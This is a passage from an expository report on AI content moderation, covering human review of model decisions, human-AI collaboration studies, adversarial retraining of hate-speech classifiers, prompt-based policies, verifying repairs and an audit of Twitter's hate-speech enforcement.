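Reviewers' r and w vary with the type of content, and reviewers may help least in the category where the model most needs correction. In the earlier example of five annotators, only two knew the community that used the coded phrase. If a platform assigns each post at random to one reviewer from a similar pool, r for coded threats can't be much above 40 percent. If half of those who know the phrase defer to the model's "no violation", r is 20 percent and the break-even rate rises to 9.1 percent. Reviewing the 400 listed posts then corrects six errors and reverses about seven correct decisions.

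These rates are hard to measure. A team can take a random sample of reviewed decisions and have other people judge the posts again, but 1,000 such decisions would include only about 18 model errors. If the reviewers had corrected nine of them, the 95 percent interval for r would be 29 to 71 percent. With w at 2 percent, the break-even rate could then be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.5 percent. Sampling more heavily from a category where the model often errs gives a better estimate of r, but only for that category.

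Accuracy also treats a missed threat and a wrongly removed post as equally bad. On its own, the model misses 95 threats and wrongly flags 90 posts. After review of all 10,000 posts, the platform misses about 66 threats and wrongly removes 223 posts. If one miss does as much harm as ten wrong removals, total harm falls from 1,040 units to 879, although accuracy drops by a point. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, reviewing everything is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 4.5 wrong removals. A newspaper whose court reports are repeatedly removed would set that ratio lower than someone the threats target.

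### Against the better of the two

If a reviewer ignores the model and is wrong on a share h of posts, whatever the model decided, the reviewer corrects a share 1 − h of the model's errors and wrongly reverses a share h of its correct decisions. The model's break-even error rate is therefore h. Review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model, and in that case the platform could do just as well without the model's decision. For the two together to be more accurate than either alone, the reviewer has to overrule the model mostly when it is wrong.

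Human review often fails to improve individual decisions. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing disease and spotting fake reviews, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. MIT Sloan (2024) described the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question.

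| People plus AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first two rows answer different questions. A vendor can truthfully report that moderators make better decisions with its model than without it, while the model would have done better still without the moderators. A platform that already runs a model and is thinking of adding reviewers needs the comparison with the model. (The figure for people alone may also be somewhat inflated, since the researchers found signs that experiments showing a benefit were more likely to be published.)

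The last two rows fit the break-even condition. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. Moderation is a decision task, in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. On such tasks, people and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

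A platform can't use these averages to predict what will happen in its own queue, because results varied greatly between experiments. Most experiments also measured overall accuracy, which can hide important failures. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even when AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Missing incitement could be such an error, though reviewers can prevent it only if they recognize incitement.

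The AI in those experiments was mostly older than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the evidence, using AI agents to search the literature, select experiments on generative AI and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it isn't evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. The agents may have missed studies or misread designs, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, an almost entirely new set of studies showed the same pattern.

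### When the advice is wrong

Researchers use "overreliance" for accepting a model's output when it is wrong and "underreliance" for rejecting it when it is right. Overreliance lowers r, and underreliance raises w. An experiment on reporting illegal posts shows how much a screen's design can change both.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) recruited 489 people in Germany through Prolific, an online panel, and analyzed answers from 450. Each participant read a feed of 12 invented posts, ten harmless and two illegal under German law. To report a post, participants had to choose the provision it broke, as on Facebook's reporting form. One group of 150 had no help. Another saw a single highlighted provision with a short justification. The third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none preselected.

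The researchers gave everyone in the two assisted groups correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. Some of the wrong advice was close to the truth. For example, a post that called refugees an infestation is incitement to hatred, but the advice might cite public incitement to crime. Other wrong advice cited a provision that was related but too broad, such as defamation of religions, or an irrelevant one, such as the law on private photographs. The group that saw arguments was also steered toward the wrong provision, which was presented with the stronger case.

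| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the advice was wrong (r) | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision when the advice was correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong provision when the advice was correct (w) | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Break-even error rate, w / (r + w) | 22% | 20% |
| Median time when the advice was correct | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When shown a single wrong suggestion, more than half of the participants chose a wrong provision. Showing them arguments instead raised the share of correct answers by 28 percentage points. The benefit was greatest when the suggestion was wrong but close to correct, and much smaller when it was irrelevant, since people often rejected irrelevant suggestions anyway. The near misses matter most for a moderation team because reviewers are there to catch plausible mistakes.

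The break-even rates in the table are not in the paper but follow from its results, and both are close to 20 percent. When the advice is wrong half the time, as it was in the study, people given a single suggestion are right in 66 percent of cases and people given arguments in 78 percent, compared with 50 percent for the advice alone. If the advice were wrong only 10 percent of the time, the two groups would be right in about 83 and 81 percent of cases, and the advice alone in 90 percent. Arguments lead to more accurate decisions than a single suggestion only when the advice is wrong in more than about 14 percent of cases.

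That projection assumes people would treat the advice the same way if it were usually right, but they might well trust it more. The 4.7-point difference with correct advice could also be chance, in which case the arguments might not reduce accuracy at all. Sekwenz and colleagues tested accuracy only between the two assisted groups, not against the unassisted group, so the experiment doesn't establish whether either form of advice was better than none. The participants were ordinary users, not trained moderators, and the researchers excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the results leave out the mistake that would matter to the newspaper.

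Choosing the right law did not lead people to choose milder measures, either. When the wrong advice pointed to an overly broad provision, 82 percent of people given a single suggestion and 92 percent of those given arguments chose a severe measure such as removal. The difference may be due to chance.

### Telling people where a model fails

A platform that has confirmed a category failure could warn its reviewers about it, for example that the model wrongly flags 60 percent of news reports that quote slurs. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings on three other tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

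The researchers recruited 225 crowd workers, 25 for each combination of task and condition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly. In the bird task, the AI often confused two species of woodpecker. The researchers simulated the AI, writing its answers so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other, or 73 percent overall. They told participants that it was 90 percent accurate.

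| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The percentages come from Vaccaro and colleagues' discussion of the experiment. On both tasks, people with warnings did significantly better than people working alone, but they beat the AI only on birds. On satellite images, people were right about 90 percent of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference.

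The study's clearest case of overreliance involved two woodpecker species. People could tell them apart on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's answers without a warning. Adding the warning restored their accuracy. Similarly, a reviewer who would recognize a quotation in a court report on their own might instead accept a model's confident "hate speech" label.

In the review task, warnings didn't improve participants' accuracy on the groups where the AI was weak. Participants learned that the AI was usually wrong about, for example, reviews with many exclamation marks, but they couldn't tell a fake from a genuine one themselves. Each review was either fake or genuine, so a person who reversed the AI's answer on every item with a warning and accepted it elsewhere would have been right on 26 of the 30 items, or 87 percent. Participants who saw warnings averaged 69 percent.

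Some of the improvement came from items that carried no warning. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who knew where the AI failed tended to rely on it more everywhere else, where it was right 95 percent of the time. This helps if the list of weak spots is complete. Reviewers who are warned about quoted slurs but not about coded incitement may trust the model more on coded incitement than they did before the warning.

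The experiment supports warning reviewers about a known failure, at least when they know enough to do better than the model. But it was small, and overall accuracy with warnings was not significantly higher than with the AI's answers alone in any task. Participants' stated trust in the AI was about the same with and without warnings, so asking moderators how much they trust a model would probably not show whether a warning had worked.

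### Learning from the outcome

People in such experiments seldom find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes the 2024 meta-analysis too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of its 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

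When people got this feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in experiments that also explained the AI's answers. In those, g was 0.30 with feedback, although the interval still included zero, and −0.31 without it, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who cannot find out that the AI's explanations are sometimes bad.

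This might account for some of the conflicting findings on explanations. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 update linked them to a larger improvement over people alone, which is the easier comparison. But none of the original studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also cite a more basic objection by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many of these experiments didn't give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to work out the correct answer.

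Moderators get less feedback on their decisions than most study participants do. A moderator who leaves up a coded threat rarely hears about it again, and one who wrongly removes a post learns of the mistake only if the user appeals and the platform tells the original reviewer. A platform could provide feedback by mixing in posts that a panel has already labeled and showing reviewers the panel's decision after they make their own, but this feedback would be wrong wherever the panel's label was wrong.

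### Rules for when to trust a model

People can also decide in advance which kinds of cases to leave to the model, instead of checking its decisions one at a time. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this on toxic comments in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). A person writes a list of keywords, and the system reports a comment only if it contains one of them and the model predicts that it is toxic. Ordinary keyword rules, which many Reddit moderators use, report every comment that contains a listed word.

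The researchers trained a model based on BERT, an early language model, on 70,000 Wikipedia comments. They then recruited 240 crowd workers. Half wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, which the model had not been trained on and handled much worse. Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. One of the four groups saw no model output and wrote ordinary keyword rules. The other three saw the model's predictions alone, with the decisive words highlighted, or with the highlights and a list of the 15 words that most often influenced the model. Nobody saw the correct labels or the model's accuracy.

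On Wikipedia, combining people's rules with the model gave higher precision than either the model alone or ordinary keyword rules, even though people never reviewed the comments to be moderated one by one. On Reddit, the rules also made the model more precise, but people who wrote ordinary keyword rules without a model did at least as well.

The model's output seems to have misled some participants on Reddit. More than half of those who saw it chose a common swear word as a rule, although people on Reddit often use the word harmlessly. The word was not among the ten most popular choices of those who worked without the model. It was on the list of influential words, and the group that saw the list had lower precision than the group without a model. Highlights and lists helped people write rules faster but did not improve the rules.

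This success is measured in precision, and a rule of this kind can only cancel flags. If the model passes a coded threat, the threat stays up whatever keywords people choose. In terms of the break-even condition, people can correct some false positives and lose some true positives, but they can't correct any misses. Lai and colleagues made this choice because volunteer moderators can't keep up with all toxic comments. They mention that a site could send the remaining comments to people or to another model, but the experiment didn't include that step.

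Keywords are also a crude way to identify where a model is reliable. One of the model's false positives on Reddit was a comment by a Pakistani user who described being baited into typing a slur for Pakistanis and then banned for it. A rule to trust the model on comments with that slur would leave this error uncorrected. The platform in the quoted-slur example would need a rule that also accounts for quotation marks, as well as labeled posts to check the rule against, which the participants didn't have.

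The model is long obsolete, but dividing up the work still looks promising. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results than the other experiments, even when compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The researchers caution that those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

### Faster but no more accurate

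Professional moderators already know the policy, so they may learn little from an explanation, but it might still save them time. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does with 25 moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule it supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with the relevant words marked and labeled, for example as the target or as a dehumanizing comparison.

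This study also simulated the model. The best available system for producing such labels was not good enough, with an F1 of 0.53, so the researchers used labels from a human-annotated dataset. Eighty percent of the posts were hateful and came with a correct explanation, 10 percent were hateful with a wrong one, and 10 percent did not break the policy.

The moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. Marked words reduced this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent. The general policy rule did not save time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. With marked words, nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. All three had started the experiment with that setting and may still have been getting used to the posts.

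The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on posts where the explanation was wrong. This suggests that professionals may be less prone to overreliance than the crowd workers and ordinary users in the other experiments. But the moderators were asked only to judge the posts, not to find mistakes in the explanations, and a wrong explanation of a hateful post still pointed to the right decision. The study could test whether moderators would be swayed by an explanation that wrongly called a post hateful only on the 10 percent of posts that were harmless.

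The study doesn't show whether the moderators improved on the model. In the setting without explanations, their accuracy ranged from 73 to 92 percent, while a program that removed every post would have scored 90. Crowd workers supplied the correct answers, but the moderators were applying Snapchat's own policy, so these scores don't show that most moderators were worse than such a program. Calabrese and colleagues note that platforms normally treat their professional moderators' decisions as the truth. A fair comparison would need labels from people who know Snapchat's policy and a mix of posts closer to the moderators' real queue, since nine out of ten posts in the study were hateful.

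## Correcting the model after a failure is found

Restoring wrongly removed reports one at a time leaves the model unchanged. In the quoted-slur example, the team already knows that the model's errors have three causes, and no single remedy fixes all of them. Of the 78 wrong flags in its sample, 64 were misreadings, nine had scores just over the threshold, and five came from software that cut the article short.

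| Cause | Remedy | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold strikes a bad balance | Move the threshold | Permitted and violating posts with similar scores |
| The model has learned a misreading | Add examples of the posts it confuses, or correct the training labels that taught the mistake | Posts unlike the new examples |
| The policy is ambiguous | Decide what the rule means and rewrite it | Posts that the model misjudges even under a clear rule |
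| The model can't learn the category, but software can recognize it | Send those posts to people | Posts that the routing rule doesn't pick up |
| The model receives incomplete text | Repair the software | Errors on complete text |

### What a higher threshold does

Moving the threshold is the quickest of these remedies, so a team may try it whatever caused the failure. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.92 would fix the nine borderline cases, which correspond to about 270 news reports a month. Sparing half of the wrongly removed reports would require raising it to 0.96, the median score of those reports. The next table shows what might happen to a month of posts, excluding the 300 that reviewers couldn't settle. All the figures are invented, and those for posts without a quoted slur are new.

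| Posts | Number | Removed above 0.90 | Removed above 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports that quote a slur (permitted) | 3,900 | 2,340 | 1,170 |
| Other permitted posts | 300,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Attacks with a slur in quotation marks | 1,800 | 1,620 | 1,110 |
| Other hate speech | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,600 |

With a higher removal threshold for all posts, the platform makes 2,370 fewer wrong removals but leaves up 2,910 more attacks, so it makes more errors in total than before. It still removes 30 percent of the news reports because the model gives reports and attacks nearly the same scores, and no threshold can separate them. Raising the threshold only for posts with a quoted slur would leave up 510 more attacks instead of 2,910, but it would not keep any more of the reports up.

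Meta's figures after it loosened its rules in January 2025 suggest a similar trade-off. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while violating content remained about as common as before in most problem areas. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that violent content, bullying and harassment had increased on Facebook. Meta changed its policies and its enforcement together, so these figures can't isolate the effect of changing a threshold.

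### Rounds of attack and retraining

When a model has learned to misread certain texts, it needs new training examples, and people can write them deliberately. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write texts to fool a hate-speech model. The first model was trained on 11 existing datasets with about 469,000 entries. Annotators saw how the model classified each text and could adjust their next attempt. Other annotators checked the labels, the researchers trained a new model with the added texts, and the annotators then tried to fool that model. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts.

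From the second round on, half of the texts were copies edited just enough to reverse the correct label. Some edits quoted the hateful sentence or commented on it. A team repairing the quoted-slur failure would also need pairs of original and edited texts. If it added only the 78 news reports, labeled as permitted, the model might learn that quotation marks make any slur acceptable.

Annotators fooled the first model with 54.7 percent of their texts and the fourth with 27.7 percent, even though they had become more skilled by then. The next table shows each model's macro-averaged F1, as a percentage, on each round's held-out test texts. About half of the test texts came from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

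| Model | Round 1 texts | Round 2 texts | Round 3 texts | Round 4 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before any attacks | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| Second, after round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Third, after round 2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Fourth, after round 3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

The second model scored twice as high as the first on round 1 texts, but no higher on texts from rounds 3 and 4. Part of the gain on round 1 arose because annotators had written those texts specifically to fool the first model. The third model improved on texts from every later round, including texts written after its training. That is good evidence that people's attacks can improve a model beyond the cases they find. However, the later models also had more training data, so the attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

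On *HateCheck*, the collection of written tests, accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first model to 95 percent for the fourth. The second model did better than the first on hateful texts, getting 91 percent right, but worse on permitted ones, getting only 67 percent right. The final score probably overstates the improvement a little, because Vidgen and colleagues had pointed annotators to weaknesses similar to those that *HateCheck* tests.

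### Teaching use against mention

A model that misreads quoted slurs is confusing use with mention, and a team can try to correct this with instructions instead of retraining. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* tests this approach with GPT-4. The prompts included a definition of the distinction, a statement that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, examples, and instructions to reason in steps, deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language before judging it.

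| Prompt | Counterspeech wrongly flagged as hate | Hate speech caught |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation of the distinction | 8.9% | 80.0% |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.4% | 79.8% |
| Examples only | 5.0% | 79.8% |
| Definition, examples and reasoning in steps | 1.6% | 77.6% |

The full prompt removed more than four-fifths of the wrong flags and lost only about 3 percent of the hate speech that GPT-4 had caught. The first figure in the table has a margin of about five points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The permitted texts were replies that argued against hate, mostly in the writer's own words, so the result may not apply to texts such as court reports, which quote slurs without arguing against them. Without the new instructions, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 percent of the replies that contained quotation marks and 7 percent of the others, although with so few quotations the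 difference could be chance. The researchers also warn that people can disguise an attack as a mention.

### Rewriting the policy in the prompt

When a model is given its policy as text in the prompt, one edit to that text can clarify an ambiguous rule for both the reviewers and the model. For example, a policy might ban "slurs used to attack people" but exempt news coverage without defining it. Reviewers may disagree about whether the exemption covers a blogger who reports on a trial. The policy team has to decide this before anyone can call the model's answer wrong. It can then add the decision to the prompt.

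More detailed instructions tend to help. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), software researched and drafted detailed policies in five areas of harm. Two small language models moderated more accurately with these policies than with bare definitions or a few examples.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares giving models written instructions with giving them examples, using a real platform's policy. Its benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, a quarter of them a random sample of published posts. Members of the research team labeled the posts. The written instructions consisted of definitions of the labels, the reasons behind the policy, and detailed rules with exceptions. In the examples condition, models saw the definitions, ten safe posts, and, for each label, ten posts that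 Bluesky's moderation service had acted on.

| Model, on random posts | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Instructions | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Typical examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Instructions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The two methods worked equally well for Gemini. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy, so catching one more would raise recall by about four points, and small gaps between models mean little. Gemma's F1 also changed only slightly, but with examples it caught more violations and wrongly flagged more permitted posts, much as lowering its threshold would. The examples made Gemma more than six times slower.

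The detailed rules and exceptions improved the instructions most, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged. Using the moderated posts most similar to the one under review as examples worked badly, because models then flagged too much. This could easily happen with quoted slurs, since the most similar moderated posts would be attacks with the same word and the examples would include few permitted uses.

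Rewriting a prompt can also have unintended effects. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that models are sensitive to the prompt's structure and formatting as well as to the rule it expresses. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the method is too unstable to use without thorough evaluation. Zhang and colleagues' results on separate criteria support this argument, because their models often gave the same verdict whichever criterion the prompt contained.

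### Models trained to follow a changing policy

Some developers train models to respond to the policy they receive. *SingGuard* (2026) describes how a model can learn to give familiar content a fixed label and then ignore a new rule in its prompt. To prevent this, SingGuard's developers edit the rules, for example by adding an exemption, and relabel the same content to match. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) used contradictory examples to train a small model to interpret policies instead of memorizing one. They report that it matches or beats much larger models in seven areas of harm, but two of the six researchers work at Zentropi, the company that released it.

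In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their verdict on an image when the policy changes. An exposed body, for example, might be acceptable under a policy for medical education but not under one for families. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 tests, and nearly every image was permitted in some tests and prohibited in others. Besides F1, they calculated a policy-shift score, which gives credit only when a model correctly changes its answer for the same image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an F1 of 61 but a policy-shift score of 2, so it mostly gave an image the same verdict under any policy. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower F1, 58, but a policy-shift score of 46.

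Song and colleagues then trained their own model on matched pairs, each showing one image under a policy that permits it and a policy that blocks it. The model reached a policy-shift score of 72. Its accuracy was 86 percent under the kinds of policy used in training and 70 percent under new kinds, so a platform couldn't assume the model would handle its next policy revision equally well.

Another approach stores the policy in past decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A model extracts a post's main claim and riskiest passages, and software finds up to 16 similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own label, and people review posts that have no such case. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing the model.

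In the company's test, a policy revision changed the correct label of 10,000 of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. The average precision of an ordinary fine-tuned model fell from 77 to 65 percent, while CaseLaw's fell only from 85 to 83. To get that result, staff would have had to relabel about 8,000 cases in CaseLaw's library, if the revised labels were spread evenly. The paper doesn't make clear whether the fine-tuned model had new labels to learn from, and if it had none, the comparison favors CaseLaw. Because the posts stayed the same, the test doesn't show how well either model handles new slang.

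### Sending a category to people

Rewriting the policy may not fix a model's errors on reclaimed slurs. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, most of them older, on 300 posts labeled by members of the groups concerned. They added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt and checked whether each changed answer was a correction or a new error. Most changes were corrections for Gemma 2, but new errors for Llama 3 and WildChat.

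Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 on reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But its average violation score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the edit worked like a threshold change and didn't help the model tell the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the edit may have helped a little, but it also made the model more likely to miss real abuse. Chance and Chang could not steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard through the prompt, and WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

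Some of these errors come from missing information. The same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it, and the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A model that sees only the text can't check whether that's true. Reviewers can do better if they know the community and can see the account and the conversation.

While the team works on the model, human review is a good way to handle flagged posts that contain quoted slurs. Software can find these posts, and there are about 4,170 a month. Reviewers who correct half of the model's errors and wrongly reverse 2 percent of its correct decisions would restore 1,170 news reports and about 32 attacks. The threshold of 0.96 spares the same number of reports but lets through 2,910 more attacks. At the 18 seconds per post that Snapchat's moderators needed, the reviews would take about 21 hours a month,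 though news articles take longer to read.

### Why the original errors are a poor test

Testing a repaired model only on the 78 reports that the old version wrongly flagged can make a useless repair look successful. Suppose the new version still flags 60 percent of permitted reports, but flags a different, random set of them. It will flag about 47 of the 78, so about 31 will seem fixed. It will also flag about 31 of the 52 permitted reports that the old version got right, and the team will miss these new errors if it checks only the original ones. In practice, two versions share many errors, which makes the apparent improvement smaller. Training on the 78 reports makes it larger, because the model can memorize them.

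ModerationBench shows how selecting cases can distort a score. Bluesky's own moderation system had an F1 of 0.91 on posts it had already flagged, where its recall was 100 percent by definition. On random posts, its recall was 12 percent and its F1 was 0.22.

New test cases can still resemble the training examples too closely. In the second round of their study, Vidgen and colleagues found that the model did well on new texts from annotators whose other work it had trained on. When they held back all the work of some annotators, its performance dropped substantially. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained models on part of *HateCheck* and tested them on the rest. The models improved on unseen tests from the same broad class as the training examples, but got worse on other classes and on ordinary hate-speech data.

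### Verifying the repair

The team therefore needs to draw a new random sample after the repair, using the same rule as for the original 200 posts, and have reviewers judge it without seeing the model's decisions. If the new model wrongly flags 13 of 130 permitted reports, its false-positive rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 16 percent. The old rate was 60 percent, so the improvement is real. But the same sample might contain only about 60 attacks, too few to rule out a modest loss of recall.

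To check whether the new model distinguishes quotations from attacks better or just flags less, the team can set each version's threshold to catch the same share of attacks (equal recall) and then compare their false positives. If the new model no longer produces fewer of them, the correction has only had the same effect as raising the threshold. This comparison also works for a model that takes its policy as a prompt, because such a model can return a probability, as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and a threshold can be applied to it.

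Matched pairs test more directly whether the model can tell a reported slur from an insult. The team takes court reports that the model hasn't seen and edits a copy of each so that the writer uses the slur as an insult. A pair counts as correct only if the model leaves the report alone and flags the insult. A model that has learned to ignore anything in quotation marks would get every report right but fail every pair in which the insult is also in quotation marks. Such a model would let through the 1,620 quoted attacks that the platform now removes each month, and users would soon learn to put their attacks in quotation marks.

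To check whether the correction made other categories worse, the team can run the old and new versions on the same live traffic and review a random sample of the posts on which they disagree. Suppose the two versions disagree on 3,000 posts, and reviewers who check 300 of them find that the new version is right on 180 and wrong on 120. The new version has then fixed about 1,800 errors and introduced about 1,200. The net gain of 600 would be misleading if most of the 120 new errors were missed harassment, so the team should sort them by category. This sample leaves out coded threats that both versions miss, so the team also needs a random sample of all decisions.

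The team also has to repeat the audit, because users invent new wording and the platform revises its rules. A fixed set of old posts can show whether an update has brought back a known failure, if someone relabels the posts after each policy change. A fresh random sample shows how the model handles current language. The results are easier to compare if the same reviewers label both sets each time, using the same written criteria.

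A change in how a platform measures violating content can look like a change in the amount of that content. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta said it would start using AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. If a figure then changes, readers won't know whether the content or the measurement has changed unless Meta also publishes results from both methods for the same period.

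## Evidence from platforms in operation

Platforms rarely publish the labeled samples behind their error figures, so outsiders can't check the figures. Twitter, now X, was easier to study for some years because it gave researchers broad access to public posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used data from that period for what they believe is the first global audit of how a major platform enforces its hate-speech rules.

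### One day of tweets, five months later

The audit starts from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, which another team had collected about ten minutes after posting. Tonneau and colleagues drew samples of original tweets in eight languages and, for English, in four countries. Each of the 12 samples has 30,000 tweets picked at random and 15,000 picked in proportion to their early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000. Three trained native speakers labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's own policy, which banned attacks on protected groups but not general insults. The lead author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful.

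On average across the languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. In February 2023, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20 percent) were gone. This figure probably overstates enforcement, because Twitter's data didn't distinguish tweets the company removed from tweets users deleted. Of the 144, 61 were gone because Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted them.

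Scam and adult tweets disappeared far more often: 56 percent of scam tweets and 50 percent of adult tweets were gone. After adjustment for language and for features of the tweet and its author, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, and adult tweets were 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and no version of the calculation for the eight languages put it above about 3 points. Violent hateful tweets disappeared no more often than other hateful tweets, but the samples contained only 60 violent tweets, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

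Twitter may have removed some hateful tweets in the first ten minutes, before they were collected. To test this, the researchers searched the full day for nine phrases that call for killing a group. Only five of the 90 matches were real calls for violence. Those five suggest that Twitter was not immediately filtering even the most obvious cases, though tweets removed before collection can't be counted. The results also span two owners, because Elon Musk bought the company about a month into the five-month period. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the previous moderation team, since most enforcement probably happens in the first weeks.

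The 20 percent reflects Twitter's moderation as a whole, including its models, reviewers, handling of user reports and choice of what to act on, not the recall of a single model. Bluesky's moderation system caught 12 percent of violations among random posts, which suggests that such low figures are not unique to Twitter.

### Why ranking worked when classification failed

The researchers then tested whether publicly available models could have done better. They ran Perspective, GPT-5.1 (a much newer language model from OpenAI) and the most popular open models for each language. Perspective did best in all eight languages, but no threshold gave it both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because it was instructed to count "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, while the annotators' definition covered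 incitement and direct attacks.

The main obstacle is that hate is rare. At the average prevalence, a million tweets include 2,900 hateful ones. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores, so those 32,000 tweets contain roughly 1,450 hateful ones and 30,550 others. A platform that automatically removed all 32,000 would be wrong 95 percent of the time. They are still a good place for reviewers to look, because one in 22 is hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

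Many of the highest-scoring permitted tweets contained swearing or insults that were not aimed at a protected group. They made up 38 percent of the top 0.5 percent of scores. Others quoted or mentioned hate, which the model confused with expressing it. The same confusion led to the removal of the newspaper's court report.

Ranking quality, measured in the table by average precision, varied widely between languages. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each hateful tweet, going down the ranked list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the prevalence of hateful tweets, which is 0.005 for Turkish.

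| Language | Hateful share of tweets | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Best model's average precision | Annotators' Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 36 of 181 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 35 of 151 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 17 of 97 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
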